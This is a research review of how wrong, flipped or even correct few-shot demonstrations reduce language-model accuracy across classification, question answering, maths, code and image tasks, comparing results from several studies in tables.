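The averages are small compared with the losses of 10 to 40 points that random labels commonly caused in base Llama models. Instruction tuning may not explain the difference, because Long and colleagues tested no base models and used only five demonstrations. Krishna Kumar's tuned Llama model kept losing accuracy on film reviews as the number of flipped demonstrations rose from four to eight.

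Their prompts also stated the task, which gave the models a cue to answer correctly. ChatGPT in particular gained little from demonstrations beyond what an instruction could supply. Without demonstrations or a list of labels, its accuracy averaged 54.5%, and about a fifth of its answers were not usable labels. Listing the allowed labels raised its accuracy to 73.6%, and adding demonstrations left it at 73.4%.

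Long and colleagues measured separately how much demonstrations helped models give usable answers and how much they helped models tell the classes apart. For the second measure, they took only the questions where the model gave a valid label both with and without demonstrations, and subtracted the number of answers that went from right to wrong from the number that went from wrong to right. On film reviews, nearly all of the gap in GPT-3.5 Instruct came from valid answers that became wrong, as copying would produce. In Mistral, about two thirds of the gap came from unusable answers, so wrong labels mostly disrupted the answer format.

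Another experiment by Long and colleagues shows that tuned models can be misled more easily than the table suggests. They chose five correctly labelled demonstrations, all from classes other than the right one. For a favourable review, every example was an unfavourable review labelled "negative". In one version they drew the examples at random, and in another they picked those most similar to the question.

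On film reviews, ChatGPT's accuracy fell 13.3 points below its zero-shot score with the random examples and 29.8 points below it with the similar ones. Some of the drop comes from the absence of the right label in the examples, as in Liu's experiment with eight "cat" labels. But that label was missing from both sets, so the additional 16.5 points must come from the similarity between the examples and the question.

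Similar examples did more harm than random ones in all four models, by 5 to 9 points when averaged over the datasets. ChatGPT could ignore five wrong labels on film reviews but still copy a wrong label from a similar review.

### Sound examples in reasoning models

Even good demonstrations can make reasoning models less accurate, which complicates the question. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The questions came from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

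The prompt for each question included up to three of the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 worked examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in these examples, so the style resembled the training data of the two Qwen models that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

Accuracy fell on both AIME and GPQA in all five models, including the 32-billion-parameter one. One demonstration lowered it by roughly 6 to 16 points on AIME and 1 to 5 points on GPQA. Three lowered it by up to 35 points on AIME and by 4 to 8 points on GPQA. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a loss of 6 points is about two problems, but the losses grew with each added demonstration.

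Wang and colleagues divide the process into writing the reasoning and drawing the answer from it. If x is the question, D the demonstrations, z the reasoning and y the answer, then:

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

Demonstrations can therefore do harm either when the model reasons or when it answers. One experiment tested whether they affect the answering step. Two of the models reasoned with a demonstration in the prompt, then answered from the question and their own reasoning after the demonstration was removed. This replaces the last term with p(y | x, z). Accuracy improved but stayed below the level without demonstrations, so some of the damage was already in the reasoning.

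Wang and colleagues' main explanation is that the models treat a similar problem as the same problem and copy steps from it. In their example, the demonstration arranges the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The question asks about numbers divisible by 22 that use the same digits. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18. They present this as a misapplied step.

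The copied step is correct if the number uses each digit from 1 to 8 once. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, and it can't exceed (5 + 6 + 7 + 8) − (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 16. The difference must therefore be zero, so both sums are 18. This step is not evidence of harmful copying, though the model may have gone wrong elsewhere, for instance by not requiring the last digit to be even.

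A second example is more convincing, although Wang and colleagues classify it as a failure to transfer the strategy. The demonstration listed pairs of neighbours that could not go together. The question was about choosing chairs in a row of 16 so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out three in a row but allows two. The model instead ruled out any two adjacent chairs, so it seems to have carried over the demonstration's rule.

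Two examples can't show how often copying happens. Long demonstrations might also distract a model without it copying anything, and comparing them with unrelated examples of the same length would help separate distraction from copying.

Wang and colleagues also tried a method designed to prevent copying. The model compares the demonstration problem with the new one, notes which ideas carry over, and then solves the new problem without seeing the worked solution. With this method, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.0% on AIME, up from 42.0% without demonstrations. Taking the most common of three answers, without demonstrations, gave 46.7%, so most of the gain could have come from extra computation.

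Given these results, a test of wrong demonstrations has to compare them with correct ones of similar length and content, rather than with the zero-shot score. If a reasoning model drops 16 points below its zero-shot score after one correct example and 20 points after one with an error, the error itself accounts for only 4 points.

Many users of reasoning models may never encounter this problem, because developers advise against such prompts. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without demonstrations, and OpenAI recommends against using chain-of-thought prompts with its reasoning models.

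### Wrong examples and chains of thought

Wang et al. did not test wrong demonstrations. In the flipped-label experiments by Wei et al., Halawi et al. and Kossen et al. (all 2023) and by Gao and Gao (2026), models gave labels directly, without a chain of thought, so the results can't show whether reasoning would have exposed the errors.

The closest evidence comes from Jiao and colleagues, who tested four small models that wrote out their reasoning. A single corrupted demonstration still misled the models. Writing out the steps did not reliably make them follow the majority of the examples, even though each sum was easy to check.

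By contrast, Wei and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 in which logically incorrect reasoning in the demonstrations did not hurt performance on multi-step tasks. Those models had not been trained to write long chains of thought and reasoned because the prompt showed them how.

The most relevant result for more capable models comes from Nam and colleagues, who found that wrong earlier replies to the same question made GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less accurate. Extensive further training had not fully protected these models from the influence of wrong answers in the conversation. But the test did not show whether they would apply a false rule to a new question. All three developers had also released stronger models by October 2026.

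A model may point out the errors in its chain of thought and still copy them in its answer. After writing that the labels seem reversed, it might answer normally, or it might interpret the reversed rule as what the user intended and follow it. Reasoning could even increase copying, because stating the false rule can help the model apply it more consistently. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to run the same model with and without reasoning, specify in the prompt whether to follow the examples or the truth, and record both the final answer and any comments about the labels in the reasoning.

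## Which tasks suffer most

Most tests of wrong demonstrations use classification. People also use few-shot prompts to answer questions, solve maths problems and write code, where a wrong answer can be any text. The few studies of these tasks report losses ranging from almost nothing to more than half of a model's score. Much of the difference comes from what the experimenters substituted for the right answer and how they chose the demonstrations.

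### Open questions and reading comprehension

*On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small instruction-tuned model, on six tasks with free-form answers. NQ and WebQ consist of general-knowledge questions, SQuAD and SCIQ supply a passage that contains the answer, and GeoQuery and NL2Bash require code. The main measure is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference answer.

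The researchers replaced the answers in 20, 40 or 60% of a large pool of solved examples. Some replacements were unrelated to the question, such as an answer from a different task, so a science question could be paired with a line of code. Others were plausible but false answers written by GPT-4. They then chose demonstrations from the pool at random, by similarity to the question, or by a method that favours examples similar to the question but different from each other. The next table gives scores averaged over the six tasks.

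| Choice of demonstrations | No errors | Unrelated, 20% | Unrelated, 40% | Unrelated, 60% | Plausible, 20% | Plausible, 40% | Plausible, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.9 | 30.6 | 22.4 | 14.4 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 27.3 |
| Most similar | 42.6 | 33.8 | 25.1 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 35.3 | 30.1 |
| Similar but varied | 43.0 | 34.7 | 25.9 | 14.9 | 39.7 | 35.6 | 29.7 |

The model's score fell by 21 to 28 points when 60% of the answers in the pool were unrelated, and by 9 to 13 points when 60% were plausible but wrong. Choosing similar examples raised the score by about 7 points when every answer was right, but by 1 point or less when 60% were unrelated. With errors in the pool, eight demonstrations generally led to lower scores than two.

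Unrelated and plausible errors are equally wrong, but an unrelated one, such as a line of code after a science question, also removes the information about format and possible answers that Min and colleagues found so useful. Gao and colleagues likewise suggest that plausible errors still help the model recognise the task. When they raised the share of errors to 90% on the four question-answering tasks, the average score with similar examples fell from 44.0 to 6.3 with unrelated wrong answers, but only to 21.2 with plausible ones. Plausible errors are therefore the better test of whether wrong content misleads a model.

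A wrong free-form answer in the prompt can do harm that a wrong label can't. In a two-class task, a random label is right half the time and is always a possible answer to the next question. A replaced free-form answer is always wrong and seldom fits any other question, so a model that repeats it will almost certainly score zero on that question.

In one example, the demonstration asks for the smallest unit of an organ, and the test question asks for the smallest units of all living things. The right answer to both is "cells". Llama 2 answered "Earth" when the demonstration gave "Earth", and "tissues" when it gave "tissues". The model also answered "cells" after the correct demonstration, so it may have copied that answer too. The researchers did not count how often the model copied, so the share of the losses that comes from copying is unknown.

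Free-form tasks also look worse because chance accuracy is lower. A completely confused model still gets about half the answers right in a balanced two-class task, but close to none in a free-form one. A 40-point fall on SCIQ, a free-form task, could therefore come from confusion alone. The same fall from 80% on film reviews would take accuracy to 40%, below chance, so the model would have to be copying wrong answers.

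### Comparing free text with labels fairly

Gao and colleagues conclude that text generation is less robust to wrong answers than classification, but their own classification test makes this doubtful. On film reviews and news topics, wrong answers barely reduced accuracy when the demonstrations were chosen at random, but reduced it much more when the demonstrations were similar to the question. This test also used a smaller model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from Llama 2.

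Kang, Son and colleagues (2024) provide a closer comparison in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*. They replaced some of the labels in a pool of demonstrations with other labels from the same task, then gave Llama 2 7B and two other models ten demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the question. The next table gives Llama 2's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 50% wrong |
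|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 70.3 | 69.1 | 59.1 | 60.0 |
| Film reviews in five grades (SST-5) | 49.8 | 49.0 | 43.5 | 40.4 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 71.4 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 55.8 |

Accuracy fell by 6 to 15 points when 40% of the labels were wrong. In the four question-answering tasks, it fell by 7 to 10 points when 40% of the similar examples contained plausible errors. The two studies used different datasets and prompts, but together they provide no evidence that wrong labels do less harm than wrong free-text answers.

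With 40% wrong labels, Llama 2 did no better on tweets than a model that called every tweet harmless, which would score about 57%. Another way of finding examples, which mostly returned harmless tweets, made the model seem robust to wrong labels because its accuracy was already close to that baseline with correct ones. It scored 59.5% with correct labels and 60.0% with 30% wrong ones.

Kang and colleagues also trained a small model to correct the labels before the demonstrations went into the prompt. This raised Llama 2's accuracy on the tweets from 63.7% to 70.2%, averaged over the different error rates. The inputs stayed the same, so the wrong labels must have caused most of the loss.

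Gao and colleagues found that the model's own probabilities give some evidence of which examples in the prompt have wrong answers. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, was slightly higher for those examples. Because it is also higher for difficult questions, the researchers compared each example with its four nearest neighbours and replaced it if it ranked among the less probable ones. On SCIQ, this raised the score from 29.3 to 48.1 with 60% unrelated answers, and from 49.5 to 56.3 with 60% plausible ones. A model can thus assign a wrong answer a low probability and still perform worse when that answer appears in the prompt. The method helped much less when 90% of the answers were wrong, because most of the neighbours were then wrong too.

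### Wrong steps and wrong final answers

A demonstration for a maths problem often includes a chain of thought, so either the steps or the final answer can be wrong. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) changed the steps but kept the final answers correct. The tests mainly used text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, on 800 school maths problems from GSM8K and on Bamboogle, 125 questions that require combining facts.

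In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid solution takes the difference between the sisters' chocolates, 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the problem, to get 39. The researchers wrote an invalid solution by hand for every demonstration.

They also shuffled the steps in some prompts, and in others replaced the numbers and wording so that the steps were unrelated to the problem. The table gives accuracy on the maths problems and F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer, on the factual questions.

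| Steps in the demonstrations | Maths problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None, only final answers | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid, but relevant and in order | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Out of order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant to the problem | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the model kept over 80% of its performance with invalid steps, but that figure includes what it could do without any steps (15.4% on maths). Invalid steps preserved about 73% of the gain from valid steps on maths and 76% on factual questions. Irrelevant steps were far more harmful, and on maths they were worse than no steps.

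The loss on maths is too large to be chance. On 196 of the 800 problems, only one of the two kinds of prompt led to the right answer, and on 134 of those it was the prompt with valid steps. If validity made no difference, a split as uneven as 134 to 62 would be extremely unlikely. Wang and colleagues, however, take the other 62 problems as a sign that the validity of the steps is not strongly connected to the quality of the answers. On the factual questions, the split was 14 to 6, which could be chance.

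Invalid demonstrations made ordinary errors more frequent, but the model did not seem to copy the bad reasoning. Its own steps were nearly always valid when it reached the right answer. Its failures involved the same types of mistake as after valid demonstrations, such as misreading the problem or leaving out a step, although the researchers checked only 40 problems for this.

*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* compares wrong steps with wrong final answers in an 8-billion-parameter model, using up to 40 demonstrations. The tasks are GSM8K, questions about dates, and Coin Flip, in which the model tracks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each either flip it or leave it alone.

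To make the final answers wrong, the researchers left the reasoning steps unchanged and reversed yes and no in Coin Flip, or inserted random numbers and dates in the other tasks. To make the steps wrong, they kept the final answers but swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division in GSM8K, moved dates by 30 days, and replaced "flipped" with "not flipped".

With four or five demonstrations, neither wrong final answers nor wrong steps had much effect. With 40, each roughly halved accuracy on the maths problems and the date questions. On Coin Flip, wrong final answers caused the steepest fall of any task, while wrong steps did little harm.

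The contrast on Coin Flip makes sense if the model learned to reverse its conclusion. With only two possible answers, "say the opposite" is an easy rule to apply after any chain of thought. Random numbers at the end of maths solutions follow no rule. They might instead teach the model that the final answer doesn't have to depend on the steps, but the researchers did not test this.

Which kind of error does more harm therefore depends on the task. When there are only two options, reversed final answers do more. In open-ended problems, wrong steps and wrong answers do similar harm in long prompts, while in short ones the clearest measured effect is the 9-point loss from invalid steps. The long-prompt results are less certain because they come from one small model and from automatic edits that also make the text strange. For example, swapping only the operator could produce a line like "32 −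 42 = 74".

### Code

In the Codex experiment, the gap in quality between programs written after correct examples and those written after buggy ones widened as the models grew, but larger models also wrote better programs to begin with.

Gao and colleagues' two code tasks are simpler. In GeoQuery, the model translates a question about geography into a formal query, and in NL2Bash it turns a description into a shell command. The table gives Llama 2's scores when 60% of the answers in the pool were wrong.

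| Task | Choice of demonstrations | No errors | Plausible errors | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | Random | 28.0 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| GeoQuery | Most similar | 44.2 | 34.9 | 10.0 |
| NL2Bash | Random | 27.9 | 26.3 | 9.0 |
| NL2Bash | Most similar | 35.7 | 27.5 | 10.0 |

Plausible errors lowered scores by less than 2 points on either task when the demonstrations were random, but by 8 to 9 points when they were similar to the test question. Random examples may have helped Llama 2 mainly by showing the syntax of the query language, which a wrong query still does. A similar example is more useful because the model can reuse much of its code, but the model can also reuse the mistake.

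Unrelated answers did far more damage. On GeoQuery, when examples were chosen by similarity, having unrelated answers in 20% of the pool lowered the score from 44.2 to 27.3. This was the largest loss on any of the six tasks at that error rate with that selection method, and it probably came more from missing syntax than from copied bugs.

These results don't contradict the Codex experiment, in which all the examples were buggy and came just before a full programming problem. But neither study is a good guide to current coding tools, because Codex dates from 2021 and Llama 2 7B was a small general-purpose model.

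### Harm from correct demonstrations

Demonstrations can also lower accuracy when they contain no errors, so some of the losses above may have little to do with wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues tested this by rewriting demonstrations while keeping each answer correct.

For film reviews, they turned sentences like "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" into "I can't say...", and changed the label from positive to negative. Every prompt contained 32 demonstrations and an instruction to classify sentiment. As a control, they replaced the reviews with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east. The next table gives percent accuracy on ordinary reviews for some of the 15 models.

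| Model | Zero-shot | Original reviews | All rewritten | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

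Llama 2 7B lost 43 points after correct demonstrations and 14 after neutral facts, so a general disruption of the prompt explains only part of the loss. The larger models in each family were mostly less affected.

This may still be a kind of imitation. In the rewritten reviews, "wonderful" comes with the label "negative" because "can't" reverses the meaning. If a model gives more weight to "wonderful" than to "can't", the demonstrations look much like ones with flipped labels. When tested on rewritten reviews instead, Llama 2 7B scored 88.7% with the rewritten demonstrations and 48.0% with the original ones. It had apparently learned something that suited the rewritten reviews and then applied it where it didn't belong. The smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models became worse even on rewritten reviews, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

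Qiu and colleagues made less drastic changes to eight logic demonstrations, adding irrelevant facts and shuffling the premises but keeping the reasoning and the answers. On the hardest problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9% and Qwen2.5 14B from 74.5% to 67.6%, while Qwen3.5 27B lost only half a point.

Adding irrelevant numbers to the problems in 16 maths demonstrations lowered Llama 2 7B's score on complex problems from 50.5% to 28.2%, even though every worked solution was correct. The 13B and 70B versions did not get worse.

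Strange text can't explain any of the accuracy gap when the correct and wrong prompts contain the same inputs, as in most flipped-label experiments. It could explain more when the experimenters rewrite the reasoning. Llama 2 7B lost 44% of its accuracy on complex maths problems when the prompt contained strange text but no errors. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* reports that wrong steps halved accuracy in a model of similar size, so some or even most of that loss could come from strange text. Strange text probably explains less of the 9 points that text-davinci-002 lost with invalid steps, because Qiu and colleagues found smaller effects in larger models.

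### Models that fail at the first example

A more extreme result comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, had models sort small photographs into four categories, such as cats and airplanes. Without examples, Qwen2-VL-2B was right 94% of the time. With one correctly labelled example, its accuracy fell to 43%. It rose to 61% with two examples before falling again, and was 38% with 64.

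Every answer was still one of the four labels, so the model was still following the format. After one demonstration, 83% of its answers repeated the demonstrated label, which can account for the whole drop. That label is right for about a quarter of the test images. If the model gives it for all of those images and is also right in the 17% of cases where it gives another label, it scores 25 + 17 = 42%, close to the measured 43%. In longer prompts, only about 35 to 42% of its answers matched the last label, compared with 25% expected by chance, so copying that label explains less of the later losses.

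When Rostami shuffled the labels among the demonstrations, accuracy stayed about the same as with correct labels. Both scores were about 50 points below the zero-shot score, so the presence of demonstrations explains nearly all of the loss for this model. Someone who compared only the shuffled and zero-shot scores might blame the wrong labels instead.

Accuracy on the photographs fell to some degree in eight of 11 open models, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 96%. Rostami reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88% to 12% after four demonstrations and then partly recovered. That result comes from one run with at most 40 images, so it is weak evidence until other researchers replicate it.

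The results are a poor estimate of how correct demonstrations affect text-only tasks. Correct demonstrations usually raise accuracy in those tasks, although *From Harm to Help* found that they lowered accuracy in reasoning models.

### The evidence by kind of task

The next table lists results from different kinds of task. The losses are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, error rates and scores.

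| Task | Study | Manipulation | Models | Loss | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Kossen and colleagues | Random labels | Llama 2 70B | About 22 points | Good: same inputs, nine tasks |
| Classification with similar examples | Kang and colleagues | 40% wrong labels | Llama 2 7B | 6 to 15 points | Fair: same pool of inputs, three tasks |
| Multiple choice | Min and colleagues | Random answers | Up to 175 billion parameters | 1.7 points | Fair: ten datasets, but little pattern to copy |
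| Inferring a hidden rule | Jiao and colleagues | One wrong demonstration | Up to 8 billion parameters | 16 points | Good evidence of copying, but artificial tasks |
| Open questions and reading | Gao and colleagues | 40% plausible errors, similar examples | Llama 2 7B | 7 to 10 points | Fair: four tasks, copying not counted |
| Queries and shell commands | Gao and colleagues | 40% plausible errors, similar examples | Llama 2 7B | About 6 points | Fair: two tasks, copying not counted |
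| Programming problems | The Codex researchers | Three buggy examples | Codex | Worse code, with a wider gap in larger models | Fair: direct comparison, but one old family |
| Maths with invalid steps | Wang and colleagues | Right final answers | text-davinci-002 | 9 points | Good evidence of a loss, little sign of copying |
| Maths and dates, 40 demonstrations | *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* | Wrong steps or wrong final answers | 8 billion parameters | About half of accuracy | Weak: no control for strange text |
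| Coin flips, 40 demonstrations | *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* | Reversed final answers | 8 billion parameters | Steepest fall of the three tasks | Fair: the pattern suggests copying |

### What predicts a large loss

In Krishna Kumar's results, the tasks that a model can already do well suffered most, with the largest gaps on film reviews, so a strong prior did not protect the model. The hidden-rule experiments show that models can also lose accuracy on tasks where they have no prior. The strength of the prior seems to have more effect on how many wrong demonstrations it takes to change a model's answers than on how much accuracy the model can eventually lose.

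The ranking of tasks can also reverse depending on whether losses are measured in points or as a share of the original score. With random examples and 60% plausible errors, Llama 2 lost 8 points on NQ and 19 on SCIQ, where it had originally scored higher. But the loss was 56% of its original score on NQ, compared with 27% on SCIQ. Neither score measures the prior directly, since SCIQ supplies a passage with the answer.

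How much a task depends on the demonstrations is a better predictor of how much wrong answers hurt it. Gao and colleagues changed how they chose the demonstrations but kept the questions and model the same, so their results show the effect of more useful demonstrations. The next table shows the benefit of choosing similar demonstrations when all the answers are right, and the loss when 60% are plausible but wrong.

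| Task | Benefit of similar examples | Loss with random examples | Loss with similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | 16.2 | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| WebQ | 9.8 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| NL2Bash | 7.8 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| NQ | 5.7 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| SQuAD | 0.5 | 14.5 | 15.6 |
| SCIQ | 0.5 | 18.6 | 19.2 |

On the tasks where similar examples raised scores most, they also caused the largest increase in points lost to wrong answers in the prompt. On SQuAD and SCIQ, they barely changed either. The pattern is partly due to higher scores having more points to lose. It also holds only for changes within a task, since SCIQ lost the most points overall even though similar examples made almost no difference to it.

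How much wrong answers hurt performance on a task depends on how far the model relies on the answers in the demonstrations. That reliance can differ from how much the demonstrations help, as in Krishna Kumar's results on duplicate questions.

The form of the answer is the weakest of the three predictors. In the audio experiments in *When Demonstrations Fail*, mismatched examples harmed speech transcription more than emotion recognition, as expected if free text is more fragile. But plausible errors in randomly chosen code examples did almost no harm, and reversed answers hurt Coin Flip more than random answers hurt open-ended maths. After 16 correct demonstrations, Qwen2-VL-2B lost 50 points at sorting photographs into categories but only 8 on VQAv2, a set of open-ended questions about images.

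Whether the errors follow a simple rule probably matters more than whether the answer is a label. Two-class labels are easy to reverse consistently, but wrong free-form answers can follow a rule too. Ye and colleagues, for example, used additions whose answers were all one too high. Plausible errors written one at a time by GPT-4 follow no such rule, so they can't teach a model a systematic mistake, though they can still confuse it or give it a wrong phrase to repeat.
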